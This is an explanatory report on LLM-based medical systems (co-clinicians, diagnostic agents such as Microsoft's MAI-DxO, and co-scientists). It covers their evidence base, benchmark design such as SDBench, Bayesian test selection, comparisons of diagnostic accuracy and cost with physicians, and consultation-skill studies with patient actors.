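# AI co-clinicians, diagnostic agents and AI co-scientists: early evidence and safety in high-stakes use

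## The three kinds of system and the terms needed

AI co-clinicians, diagnostic agents and AI co-scientists are software for medicine and biomedical research that runs on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. An AI co-clinician helps clinicians or talks with patients, while a clinician keeps authority over care. A diagnostic agent chooses which questions to ask and which tests to request, updates its hypotheses as results arrive and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. An AI co-scientist proposes, ranks and refines research hypotheses, and sometimes plans experiments or analyses data.

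The names are recent. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) announced the AI co-clinician research programme at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in *AI co-clinician*. King and Nori (2025) presented Microsoft's diagnostic agent, MAI-DxO, in June 2025 in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) developed Google's Co-Scientist and described it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. Company researchers led all of these projects, and much of the evidence about such systems comes from the people who build them.

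Mistakes have different consequences for each kind of system. Bad advice from a co-clinician can reach a patient the same day. A bad hypothesis from a co-scientist mostly wastes laboratory time, although a system that is good at biology could also help someone who wants to use biology to do harm.

### Models, reasoning and agents

A model takes in text, images or sound and produces an output. Developers first train it on billions or trillions of examples, which gives it broad knowledge, and then train it further for particular kinds of work. Users interact with a system, which combines one or more models with an interface, filters, web access and whatever else the developer has added. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as the system around it. The difference matters in medicine because a study tests one system with one model inside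 it, and next year's version under the same name may behave differently.

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. The safety report illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and interpreted every line to fit. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked each against the clues and chose coffee. Doctors are taught to approach an unexplained symptom in roughly the same way.

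Chain-of-thought prompting came before reasoning models. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) reports that prompting Flan-PaLM, a Google model, to write out its steps on medical multiple-choice questions brought no improvement over ordinary prompting. Sampling eleven chains of thought and taking the most common answer did help, by more than 7% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Developers now train models to reason in steps, and the largest gains have come in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the work. A program can't check a conversation with a worried patient in the same way, so the progress in mathematics may not carry over fully.

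An AI agent plans how to reach a goal, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it does so "with little to no human oversight". Developers turn a model into an agent with scaffolding, ordinary software that runs the model in a loop. When the model outputs a request for a web search or a blood test, the scaffolding fetches the result and the model continues from there.

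A multi-agent system divides work among several agents, which are often the same model given different instructions. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, used to train AMIE, Google's conversational medical system. The same model played a patient, a doctor, a moderator who judged when the conversation was over, and a critic who knew the true diagnosis and coached the doctor. Four such agents do not provide four independent opinions, because any gap in the underlying model's knowledge would probably affect them all.

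### One patient, three systems

A doctor might see a retired joiner of 67 who has had a dry cough for five months and now gets breathless on the stairs. The doctor would start with a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the problem. The list might include emphysema, heart failure, lung cancer, a drug side effect and pulmonary fibrosis, which is scarring of the lungs. Researchers score such lists by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries. A list with the correct diagnosis in third place counts towards top-3 accuracy but not top-1. The doctor then proposes a management plan, which covers tests, treatment and follow-up.

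A co-clinician might interview this man by text chat the day before his appointment. It asks when the cough began, what dust he breathed at work, which medicines he takes and whether he has coughed up blood. Coughing up blood would be a red flag, a sign that may indicate a dangerous condition and calls for urgent action. The co-clinician sends a summary and the transcript to his primary care physician (PCP), the doctor who gives general, first-contact care. She listens to his chest, hears crackles that a text chat could not have detected, and orders a scan. She may ignore the summary. Karthikesalingam and colleagues call this arrangement "triadic care", in which patient, physician and AI agent work together under the physician's clinical authority. Their co-clinician also answers the physician's own questions about evidence and medicines.

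The diagnostic agent starts from much less, perhaps one line giving the man's age and complaint. It asks about smoking and pet birds, then requests a breathing test, which shows small lungs rather than narrowed airways and so makes emphysema less likely. It weighs the price of a detailed scan against what the scan could settle, orders it, finds scarring at the base of both lungs and diagnoses pulmonary fibrosis. King and Nori call this stepwise process sequential diagnosis. An agent that settles on a diagnosis too early will miss things, and one without a budget might, as they warn, order every possible test regardless of cost, discomfort or delay.

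The co-scientist works with a researcher who studies the joiner's disease, not with the joiner himself. She asks it to find an already approved drug that might slow lung scarring and that her laboratory can test in cultured cells. The system searches the literature, drafts hypotheses, criticises and ranks them, and returns a short list with reasons and suggested protocols. She picks two and runs a wet-lab test, an experiment on physical biological material. Even if one works, any benefit to patients is still years away. Gottweis and colleagues designed Co-Scientist for this kind of partnership, which they call "scientist-in-the-loop".

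The three kinds of system also produce different outputs, which affects how researchers can evaluate them. A diagnostic agent's answer can be compared with a known diagnosis. A co-clinician contributes to a decision that a human makes, so its contribution is hard to isolate. A co-scientist's best output is a claim that nobody yet knows to be true. The labels describe roles, and one system can fill more than one of them. For example, a system that interviews patients and lists diagnoses is a co-clinician when a doctor uses its summary, but is much more like a diagnostic agent when researchers score its list.

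The night before his appointment, the joiner might also describe his cough to a consumer chatbot. King and Nori put health-related sessions across Microsoft's consumer AI products at over 50 million a day. The chatbot may run on the same model as a co-clinician, but no clinician sees the conversation or is responsible for it. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, written for the University of California, San Francisco, the physician Ranji advises patients not to use public LLMs for diagnosis or for triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Note-taking software has a narrower role. It drafts the record from what is said at the appointment, and someone else asks the questions.

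An image classifier might read the joiner's scan and report whether it shows scarring. Before LLMs, most medical AI systems performed a single task like this. They could match doctors on narrow tasks, but Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* that doctor and machine usually interpreted the same fixed input in those comparisons. A system that holds a conversation has to obtain its information first, so the questions it asks limit how good its diagnosis can be.

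### Degrees of authority

A system's capability is separate from its authority, meaning how much people allow it to do. At the lowest level of authority, the system informs a professional, who then acts. For example, the joiner's doctor asks which of his medicines can scar the lungs, reads the answer and decides for herself. Even at this level, the professional and the system can work together more or less closely. Everett, Bunning and colleagues observe in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* that early studies treated the LLM largely as a tool. Their trial tested workflows in which clinician and AI collaborate on the diagnosis.

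At the second degree, the system acts under supervision, meaning it deals with the patient itself while a professional can stop or correct it. Supervision varies widely. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes a clinic study of AMIE in which a physician watched every chat live over a video call, ready to intervene. In the simulated consultations of *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), oversight was asynchronous, so the physician came in after the conversation. Live oversight can interrupt a bad exchange, but it occupies a doctor for the length of the chat. Later review saves that time but comes too late for anything the patient has already read and acted on.

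A system acts alone when no professional checks its output before it has consequences. None of the three named systems has that authority over patients. King and Nori write that MAI-DxO is not yet approved for clinical use, and Karthikesalingam and colleagues state that their research collaborations are not currently meant for diagnosis, treatment or medical advice. A diagnostic agent does work alone in a benchmark, but there a wrong answer only lowers its score. The product closest to acting alone in daily life is the consumer chatbot, whose answers reach the public directly.

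The same degrees apply in a laboratory. A co-scientist may suggest an experiment or run one that a scientist has approved. One that could order materials and start work without being asked would be acting alone.

### From examination questions to clinics

Results from before 2025 are out of date because developers have since replaced the models several times. In 2023 the standard test was the written examination. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, credit Google's Med-PaLM with the first passing score on questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination, 67.2%, and report up to 86.5% for its successor, Med-PaLM 2. (The similar figure of 67.6% belongs to Flan-PaLM, the model from which Google made Med-PaLM.) By 2025, King and Nori described scores on such exams as near-perfect, and the exams no longer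 separated good systems from one another. Google's researchers had by then started using simulated consultations. Their study of AMIE, published as a preprint in January 2024 and in *Nature* in April 2025, compared it with 20 primary care physicians in text chats with patient actors, who play a patient from a script so that every doctor or system faces the same case. In March 2026 Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam reported on 100 real patients, all adults, who had used AMIE before an appointment at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In February 2026 Schaekermann and Chen, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, had announced a larger study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, to compare the AI with standard practice.

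### The ladder of evidence

That history runs up a ladder, and it helps to ask of any result which rung it stands on.

1. An examination question can show that a model holds medical knowledge and can apply it to a tidy, complete description.
2. A simulated case can show whether a system gathers information, reasons and communicates well when the patient is an actor or a case file.
3. Supervised use can show whether the system is workable with real patients, and what goes wrong while a professional stands ready to step in.
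4. A randomised comparison can show whether the system makes care better or worse than the usual way of working.
5. Monitored deployment can show how often failures and harms occur across large numbers of ordinary patients over time.

A good result at one level of testing justifies trying the next, but it doesn't reliably predict the result there. Flan-PaLM, the clearest older example, scored 67.6% on exam questions, but clinicians judged that 29.7% of its long answers to questions from the public could lead to harm, against 5.7% of answers by other clinicians. Further tuning, which produced Med-PaLM, reduced the figure to 5.9%. The test had only 140 questions, and one clinician rated each answer, but the gap between Flan-PaLM and the clinicians is hard to attribute to chance, and the exam score gave no indication of it. Later models score higher on exams. *Performance of Large Language Models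 on Cognitive Aptitude Testing* cites studies with licensing-exam results between 81% and 95%, but notes that such exams mainly measure the retrieval and use of stored knowledge.

Simulated cases often follow the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), a set of standardised consultations that examiners score against fixed criteria. Candidates usually rotate through timed stations and meet a trained patient actor at each. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) explains that the format tests practical skill rather than the knowledge tested in written exams. AI researchers have moved it online. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* recently spread each case over three text chats at least a day apart, so the management plan has to change as new information comes in. Tu and colleagues caution that the PCPs in their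 study were not used to text chat, so their results do not represent normal practice. This unfamiliarity may explain part of AMIE's lead.

The word "randomised" can also mislead. Studies with patient actors are often called randomised because chance decides whether the actor meets the doctor or the machine first. This is good practice, but the study remains on the second rung because it includes no real patients. A randomised controlled trial (RCT) assigns participants to an intervention or a comparison by chance, so that the groups differ only in what is being tested, apart from chance differences. An RCT can reveal an effect on care when the participants are patients receiving care. Supervised use without a comparison group cannot, and Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledge this limit in their own clinic study, which they do not offer as evidence of efficacy.

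Even an RCT measures only the outcomes its investigators chose. Better decisions by clinicians are much easier to detect than better health, since most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever happens there. The medical reference service epocrates, summarising a primary care trial that Agweyu and colleagues published in June 2026, reported that detecting modest gains in patient outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients. Detecting rare harms also takes large numbers of patients, which is the main reason to keep monitoring after a successful trial. Few examples of monitored deployment, the top rung, have been published. Included Health (2026) announced a paper on a patient-facing assistant that it had piloted for routine questions with continuous clinical oversight, but this is a company's account of its own pilot, and a pilot is only the first stage of monitored deployment.

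Co-scientists need a different upper half of the ladder. The lower rungs are test questions and expert ratings of hypotheses. Above them, wet-lab tests replace supervised use with patients. A drug that passes these tests must then go through clinical trials like any other.

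## How a diagnostic agent works through a case

In sequential diagnosis, the agent has a rough probability for every diagnosis on its list, and it repeatedly picks a question or test whose answer should shift those probabilities. Doctors do much the same, and so did some computer programs long before language models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to a 1968 kidney-disease program and later ones for pathology and trauma care. Those programs could reach expert level but never spread widely, because someone first had to collect from experts the probability of each finding in each disease. A language model learns a rough version of those probabilities from its training text, which avoids the need to collect them, but nobody can look them up and check them.

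### One update in numbers

Suppose the retired joiner's answers so far put pulmonary fibrosis at 20%, and the agent can order a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. (These are round figures for the sake of the arithmetic, not the record of a real lung test.)

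Among 1,000 men in his position, 200 have the disease. The test finds 180 of them and misses 20. Of the 800 who don't have it, 760 test negative and 40 test positive by mistake. So 220 men test positive, 180 of them are ill, and a positive result takes the joiner from 20% to about 82%. Only 20 of the 780 men with a negative result are ill, so a negative result takes him down to about 2.6%. This is Bayes' theorem, which for the positive result reads:

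P(disease | positive) = (0.90 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82

The starting probability matters as much as the test. If only 2% of the men had the disease, the same test would detect 18 of the 20 who were ill but also give 49 false positives, so a man who tested positive would have a 27% chance of having the disease. For most serious diseases, most people in a general clinic's waiting room have a starting probability of 2% or lower.

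An agent that runs on a language model doesn't necessarily do this calculation. Microsoft's agent includes a role instructed to update its probabilities "in a Bayesian manner", but a model following such an instruction writes the new percentages as text, and nothing guarantees that they match the formula.

### Choosing the next test, and stopping

The most informative test is not always the right one to order. Suppose treating a man who has the disease does 10 units of good and treating a man who doesn't have it does 5 units of harm. If the chance of disease is 20%, treating everybody would do more harm than good, so without a test the doctor treats nobody. With the test, the doctor treats the 220 of 1,000 men who test positive, which does 1,800 units of good and 200 of harm, a net benefit of 1.6 units per man tested. The test is worth ordering if its own risk, discomfort, delay and price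 add up to less than that.

A perfect test would find all 200 with no false alarms and be worth 2 units per man. A surgical biopsy that never erred would therefore be worth only 0.4 units more than the imperfect test. If cutting into the lung does the patient more than 0.4 units of extra harm, the imperfect test is the better choice.

The agent can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop testing. With these numbers, treatment is worthwhile once the probability of disease passes one in three. After a negative result, the joiner's probability is 2.6%, and a positive result on a second test of the same quality would raise it to only 32%. The second test can't change what the doctor does, so the agent shouldn't order it.

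Nori and colleagues describe a case in which this kind of reasoning made a large difference. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, working alone, focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of tests. Microsoft's agent considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a toxicology test and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The agent's developers chose this example, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how often it works.

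Stopping too early is the opposite failure. M3 Global Research, a market research company, describes a study in which models tended to settle on a diagnosis prematurely when several were still possible. The study appears to be a 2026 paper by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*. The researchers concluded that such models were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own.

### The SDBench test

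Microsoft built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) to test the whole diagnostic process. Earlier studies with similar cases gave the model the full write-up at once and asked for a list of diagnoses, so it never had to decide what to ask. Nori and colleagues used 304 consecutive cases from clinicopathological conferences, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. In these teaching sessions, hospital specialists reason through a difficult case whose diagnosis is by then known. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn with a biologically active teratoma, a rare tumour.

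Each case opens with two or three sentences. In one case, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding beside a tonsil, and antimicrobial drugs have not helped. The agent, which may be a person or a program, can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, and it can commit only once. It has to order tests by name, so "CBC" (a complete blood count) gets a result, but "blood work" is too vague.

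The answers come from the Gatekeeper, a second language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) with access to the full case file, including the final diagnosis. Physicians wrote its rules. It releases only what a clinician could have learned from each question or test, and it does not interpret results. It withholds any finding that would by itself prove the diagnosis until the agent orders the exact test for it.

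In early trials, doctors and models often asked for information that the published case didn't include. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, which hinted to the agent that the real doctors had investigated the case differently. The developers then had the Gatekeeper make up a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case, without indicating that it was synthetic. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses, both real and synthetic. They flagged eight as potentially problematic but agreed after discussion that none had given the diagnosis away.

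A third model, the Judge, compares the agent's final answer with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. The Judge is o3 with a scoring guide that physicians wrote. An answer scores 4 if it names the core disease but misses a secondary detail that would hardly change treatment. It scores 3 if it gives the right general category but the wrong cause or site. Only scores of 4 and 5 count as correct.

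SDBench also totals the cost of each case. Consecutive questions and examination requests count as one $300 doctor's visit, which ends when the agent orders a test. Software matches each test to a standard US billing code and looks up its price in a large US health system's 2023 price list. Nori and colleagues use cost partly as a proxy for other burdens, such as invasiveness and waiting time, but the proxy is crude because a cheap test can hurt a patient more than an expensive scan.

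The developers set aside the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, and ran nothing on them until they had finished designing their system. This kept them from tuning the design to the cases they would test it on. Using recent cases also made it less likely that the models had been trained on them, because the journal published most of the 56 after the models' training data ended.

### Five roles for one model

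Microsoft's agent, MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), is scaffolding around a language model, which may come from another company. That one model plays all five roles in what Microsoft describes as a "panel of physicians".

Dr Hypothesis ranks the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after every finding. Dr Test-Chooser picks up to three tests a round that best distinguish between the leading diagnoses. Dr Challenger argues against the top-ranked diagnosis, looks for evidence that doesn't fit it and proposes tests that could prove it wrong. Dr Stewardship pushes for cheaper tests when they would be as informative, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help. Dr Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent. After this debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis, which it may do only if its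 certainty passes a threshold.

The developers ran the panel in five variants. The cheapest answers from the case's opening sentences alone. The second can ask questions but cannot order tests. The third has a budget and sees its running total and the price of each proposed test, so it can cancel an order. The fourth works without a budget. The fifth, an ensemble, runs several unbudgeted panels on the same case and has another panel choose among their answers. Its cost includes all the tests those panels ordered, with duplicates counted once.

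MAI-DxO's developers read through cases in which it disagreed with o3 used alone. On its own, o3 tended to stay with its first diagnosis and to order tests that were reasonable for the diagnoses under consideration, without comparing how much each test would narrow them down for its cost. MAI-DxO more often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and revised it.

### Accuracy and cost

For comparison, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the US and UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians worked through the 56 held-out cases in a text chat with the same Gatekeeper. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. They diagnosed 19.9% of cases correctly, and the best physician reached 41%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, scored higher than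 that at a lower average cost.

These results date from 2025. *Science* published a peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026, with newer models and a second group of physicians who could look things up. In *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, Reuters reporter Lapid describes a comparison with general physicians "using textbooks and the internet". Physicians scored 36.1% with reference materials and 22.3% without, against 83.2% for MAI-DxO with GPT-5, according to Spider's Web's *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026). The new figures for models working alone come from Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*.

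| Who diagnosed | Version | Correct | Average bill per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, no aids | 2025 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 2025 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 2025 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, budgeted | 2025 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 2025 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | 2025 | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| Physicians with references | 2026 | 36.1% | – |
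| GPT-5 alone | 2026 | 78.9% | about $8,400 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 2026 | 83.2% | about $5,400 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 2026 | 72% | – |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5.5 | 2026 | almost 87% | slightly less than GPT-5.5 alone |

The bills cover visits and tests. Running the model itself cost about 15 cents a case in 2025.

No row of the table is both the most accurate and the cheapest. The budgeted variant with o3 cost about a fifth less than the physicians, while the ensemble behind Microsoft's headline figure of 85% cost more than twice as much as they did. The 2026 version has the same trade-off. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı* reports that a setting that gave more weight to cost scored about 81% and cost less than half as much as the comparison, and it warns against reading the results as better and cheaper in every case.

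With o3 and no budget limit, the orchestrator produced a statistically significant saving in tests, but its gain in accuracy over the model alone was too small to rule out chance. With GPT-5, accuracy rose by about four points. Weaker models gain more. Punto Informatico reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, scored 46.4% alone and almost 69% with MAI-DxO. But Inc. Russia points out that the gap between a weak model and a strong one is larger than any gain from the orchestrator, and according to Infobae, the study attributes most of the accuracy to the underlying models. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that gains naturally shrink as models approach maximum accuracy, and that the orchestrator's job is to balance accuracy against cost.

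GPT-5.5 doesn't fit this account very well. OpenAI released it in April 2026, yet it did worse alone than the older GPT-5 and gained about 15 points inside MAI-DxO. One possible explanation is that models tested alone get a short, bare prompt, and a model can be good at diagnosis but respond badly to that prompt. Some of the apparent benefit of the five roles may therefore come from better instructions. A fair test would also give the model working alone a carefully written prompt.

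### Does it out-diagnose doctors?

Microsoft's 2025 paper has a passage headed "Explaining superhuman performance". The results in the table show that such a system diagnoses better than doctors only if several assumptions about the test are true, and some of these are better supported than others.

The weakest part of the comparison is the choice of cases. The journal picks them because they are hard and instructive, and in practice a family doctor would refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the whole range, and they ask whether an AI system should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital of generalists and specialists. They argue that many places have no such hospital, and that clinicians in remote or poorly equipped settings might benefit most. That is a reasonable argument for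 building the system, but the comparison is still weak because the 2026 version again includes no specialist teams.

The 2025 study barred physicians from using search engines, language models or any other online source, a serious flaw that the new version has partly fixed. The developers said the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer, and King and Nori add that they wanted a fair comparison with "raw human performance". In the 2026 figures, reference materials raised physicians' scores by about 14 points, which closes less than a quarter of the gap to MAI-DxO. The lack of reference materials was therefore not the main reason for the gap, though other handicaps may have been. The 2025 physicians had no time limit but were asked to complete as many cases as they could, and doctors don't normally work up a puzzling patient in 12 minutes by typing.

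Nobody in the 304 cases is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the study can't measure false positives, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that always suspects something rare will do well on SDBench, where the diagnosis is often unusual. In a general clinic, the same habit would produce the 27% problem, with most positive results false and each one leading to another test. A doctor who assumes that a cough is harmless is nearly always right in practice, but would nearly always be wrong on this benchmark. Nori and colleagues say they don't know whether the gains carry over to everyday conditions.

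The Gatekeeper's invented test results may be tidier than real ones, because it writes them to fit the case and has access to the diagnosis. The physicians' review of 508 responses is good evidence that the Gatekeeper doesn't leak the diagnosis, but it doesn't address this problem. Real tests can mislead, like the one that raised 40 false alarms among 800 men without the disease, and real scans turn up odd shadows that mean nothing. In a hospital, an agent that orders many tests would be misled by some of them, but this probably happens much less in SDBench. Humans and machines faced the same Gatekeeper, so the effect needn't favour the machines, but it probably makes both look more accurate than they would be on a ward.

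The AI Judge is probably the least important part of the setup, though it sounds the most suspicious. Microsoft physicians independently graded 112 of the answers, half from the agent and half from humans. They disagreed with the Judge on five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.70 for the agent's answers and 0.87 for the humans'. The evidence would be stronger if the graders didn't work for Microsoft and the Judge weren't the same model as the best agent of 2025, but an error rate of a few per cent can't produce a gap of 47 points.

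The 2025 paper scored AI systems on all 304 cases but physicians only on the 56 held-out ones. The AI systems did better on those 56 than on the full set, so the published gap between them and physicians was, if anything, too small. However, GPT-5.5 may have seen cases from 2024 in training, whereas models trained before those cases appeared could not have. GPT-5.5's low score when used alone is some evidence, though not conclusive, against simple recall.

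The test supports the narrower claim that, on hard published cases worked through in text, MAI-DxO reaches the right diagnosis far more often than a generalist working alone. Outsiders haven't been able to repeat the test because Microsoft kept SDBench private in 2025. Infobae reports that the company now plans to open-source it.

### Tests on real emergency records

Two studies in *Science* in 2026 used records of actual emergency patients, whom no journal editor had picked for being instructive.

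Brodeur and colleagues published their study on 30 April. The researchers, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital where Google ran its clinic study of AMIE, tested o1, an OpenAI reasoning model older than o3. According to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), the team gave the model the text of the electronic record as it stood at three moments, from triage to admission, and two experienced physicians diagnosed from the same limited information. In one case, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs had improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the patient's medication was failing. The model pointed instead to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and it was right.

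In the early cases, the model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one about 67% of the time, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for the physicians, according to a news report quoted in the blog post *AI is starting to beat human doctors at making correct diagnoses* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives only the higher physician figure, which makes the lead 12 points. Either way, the lead is much smaller than on SDBench, as one would expect with cases that aren't puzzles. It also depends a good deal on which two physicians were used for the comparison.

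This is the better evidence that a model can cope with untidy records. Rodman, a clinical researcher at Beth Israel and a co-author of the study, told the station that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". But the model only read what other people had already asked, measured and written down, so the study tests how it updates a diagnosis, not how it chooses tests or decides when to stop. A nurse's note that mentions lupus, for example, already gives the model a useful clue. Rodman also doubted that the model would have done so well with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises clinicians to treat such models as a source of second opinions until prospective studies have been done.

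In the October paper, Microsoft's researchers tested the full diagnostic process by running 325 emergency cases as step-by-step encounters. The cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database whose records also come from Beth Israel Deaconess. MAI-DxO with GPT-5 diagnosed 80.3% correctly and the physicians 46.8%. The physicians' score was about ten points higher than on the journal cases and the system's was about three points lower, so the gap narrowed from 47 points to 33.5. The remaining gap is still large, which suggests that the selection of rare cases explains only part of the system's lead.

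The orchestrator added almost nothing here. GPT-5 did about as well alone, at about the same cost, and GPT-5.5 scored around 85% with or without the orchestrator. The five roles therefore seem unnecessary for emergency patients when the model is strong, and the result reflects OpenAI's models more than Microsoft's panel.

Several of SDBench's problems remain in this second test. Lapid describes the source as a major database of emergency room admissions. Hospitals admit sicker people than they send home, so healthy people are probably still scarce in the test. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that the research used simulations rather than real consultations. The agent saw no images, and no patient forgot a symptom or described it badly. The physicians again worked individually.

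Microsoft's next study is at Beth Israel Deaconess. Spider's Web reports that King told The Verge it could begin within months. Patients will go through the usual triage, consultation, tests and treatment. Those who consent will also interact with MAI-DxO directly, and the researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' independent decisions. This will be the first time the agent has to get its information from ill, worried people instead of a case file.

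## Consultation skill tested with patient actors

Consultation skill means taking a patient's history, including the parts the patient wouldn't think to mention, and noticing signs such as a limp, a wheeze or a flat voice. The clinician must also reason from these to a diagnosis and a plan, and explain both well enough that the patient knows what to do and when to come back. A diagnostic agent that works from a case file does the reasoning and may ask for some of the history, but the people who wrote the file have already gathered the rest and noticed the signs.

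A correct final diagnosis doesn't show that the consultation was good. The retired joiner's doctor could correctly guess pulmonary fibrosis from his age, trade and cough without asking whether he had coughed up blood. If the next man with the same story had lung cancer, she would wrongly diagnose him with pulmonary fibrosis too.

In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that two versions of Google's AMIE with nearly the same diagnostic accuracy differed widely in consultation skill. They tested a text version and a video version on the same 100 acted cases. The text version put the correct diagnosis first in 90% of cases and the video version in 91%. On a checklist of what the clinician should have noticed or examined, the text version earned 41% of the points and the video version 74%.

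In most outpatient visits, the history alone is enough for the diagnosis, but the exceptions can be dangerous. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a flare-up of chronic lung disease who never mentions in a text chat that he is critically short of breath, which anyone on a video call would see.

### How the systems run a conversation

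According to Tu and colleagues, the original AMIE prepares each reply by first summarising what the patient has said so far, drafting a differential diagnosis and noting which missing information would refine it. It then writes a reply that seeks this information, and checks the reply for factual errors, repetition and tone before sending it. For the joiner, the summary might read "67, dry cough five months, breathless on stairs", and the first missing item might be his medicines.

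A later version, described in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, keeps updating the summary, the differential and the list of gaps, and uses them to decide when to move to the next phase of the conversation. It takes the history first, then presents a diagnosis and a plan, and finally answers the patient's questions. If an important gap remains, it asks another question or requests a photograph, for example of a rash.

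All this takes time, which hardly matters in a text chat, but on a call a long silence makes people think the line has dropped. Google's co-clinician therefore divides the work between two agents. The Talker handles the conversation, processing audio and video and replying quickly. The Planner works in the background without having to produce speech. It tracks the symptoms gathered so far, the diagnoses still under consideration and the goals not yet met, and sends instructions to the Talker.

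Shah and colleagues show this in one acted case of myasthenia gravis, a disease in which muscles tire abnormally fast. When the patient confirmed having double vision, the Planner added a goal of inspecting the eyes, and the Talker switched from asking questions to inspecting them. The Planner then kept an eye-movement test active over several exchanges while the Talker guided the patient through one direction of gaze at a time. When the patient interrupted to ask about the disease, the Planner added a goal of explaining it.

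Karthikesalingam and colleagues also present the Planner as a safeguard that continuously checks that the Talker stays within safe clinical boundaries. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the Planner makes consultations more thorough. When Shah and colleagues removed the Planner, the co-clinician's score on the case checklists fell from 69% to 25%. The Talker on its own hurried through the call and left most of the work to in-person doctors. This test measured what the Planner adds to the consultation, but not how often it stops an unsafe remark.

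AMIE (Video), the system that Nagda and colleagues tested, has a third agent for perception. Its Talker uses minimal computing power and only the last five seconds of video, so on its own it would have no record of a cough from the start of the call. The Perception agent reviews a longer stretch and keeps a list of everything clinically relevant it has detected. The Planner holds the patient summary, the differential diagnosis, the management plan and "milestones", such as finding out exactly when chest pain began or getting the patient to move a shoulder. It does deep reasoning at most once every ten seconds.

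The Talker answers without waiting for either of them, using their latest notes, which may be a few seconds old. In simulated conversations, this cut the average delay per turn to 2.6 seconds, from 21.4 seconds with the co-clinician's older arrangement. The Talker and the patient still have to take turns, so the system can't interrupt when the patient is doing a movement wrongly.

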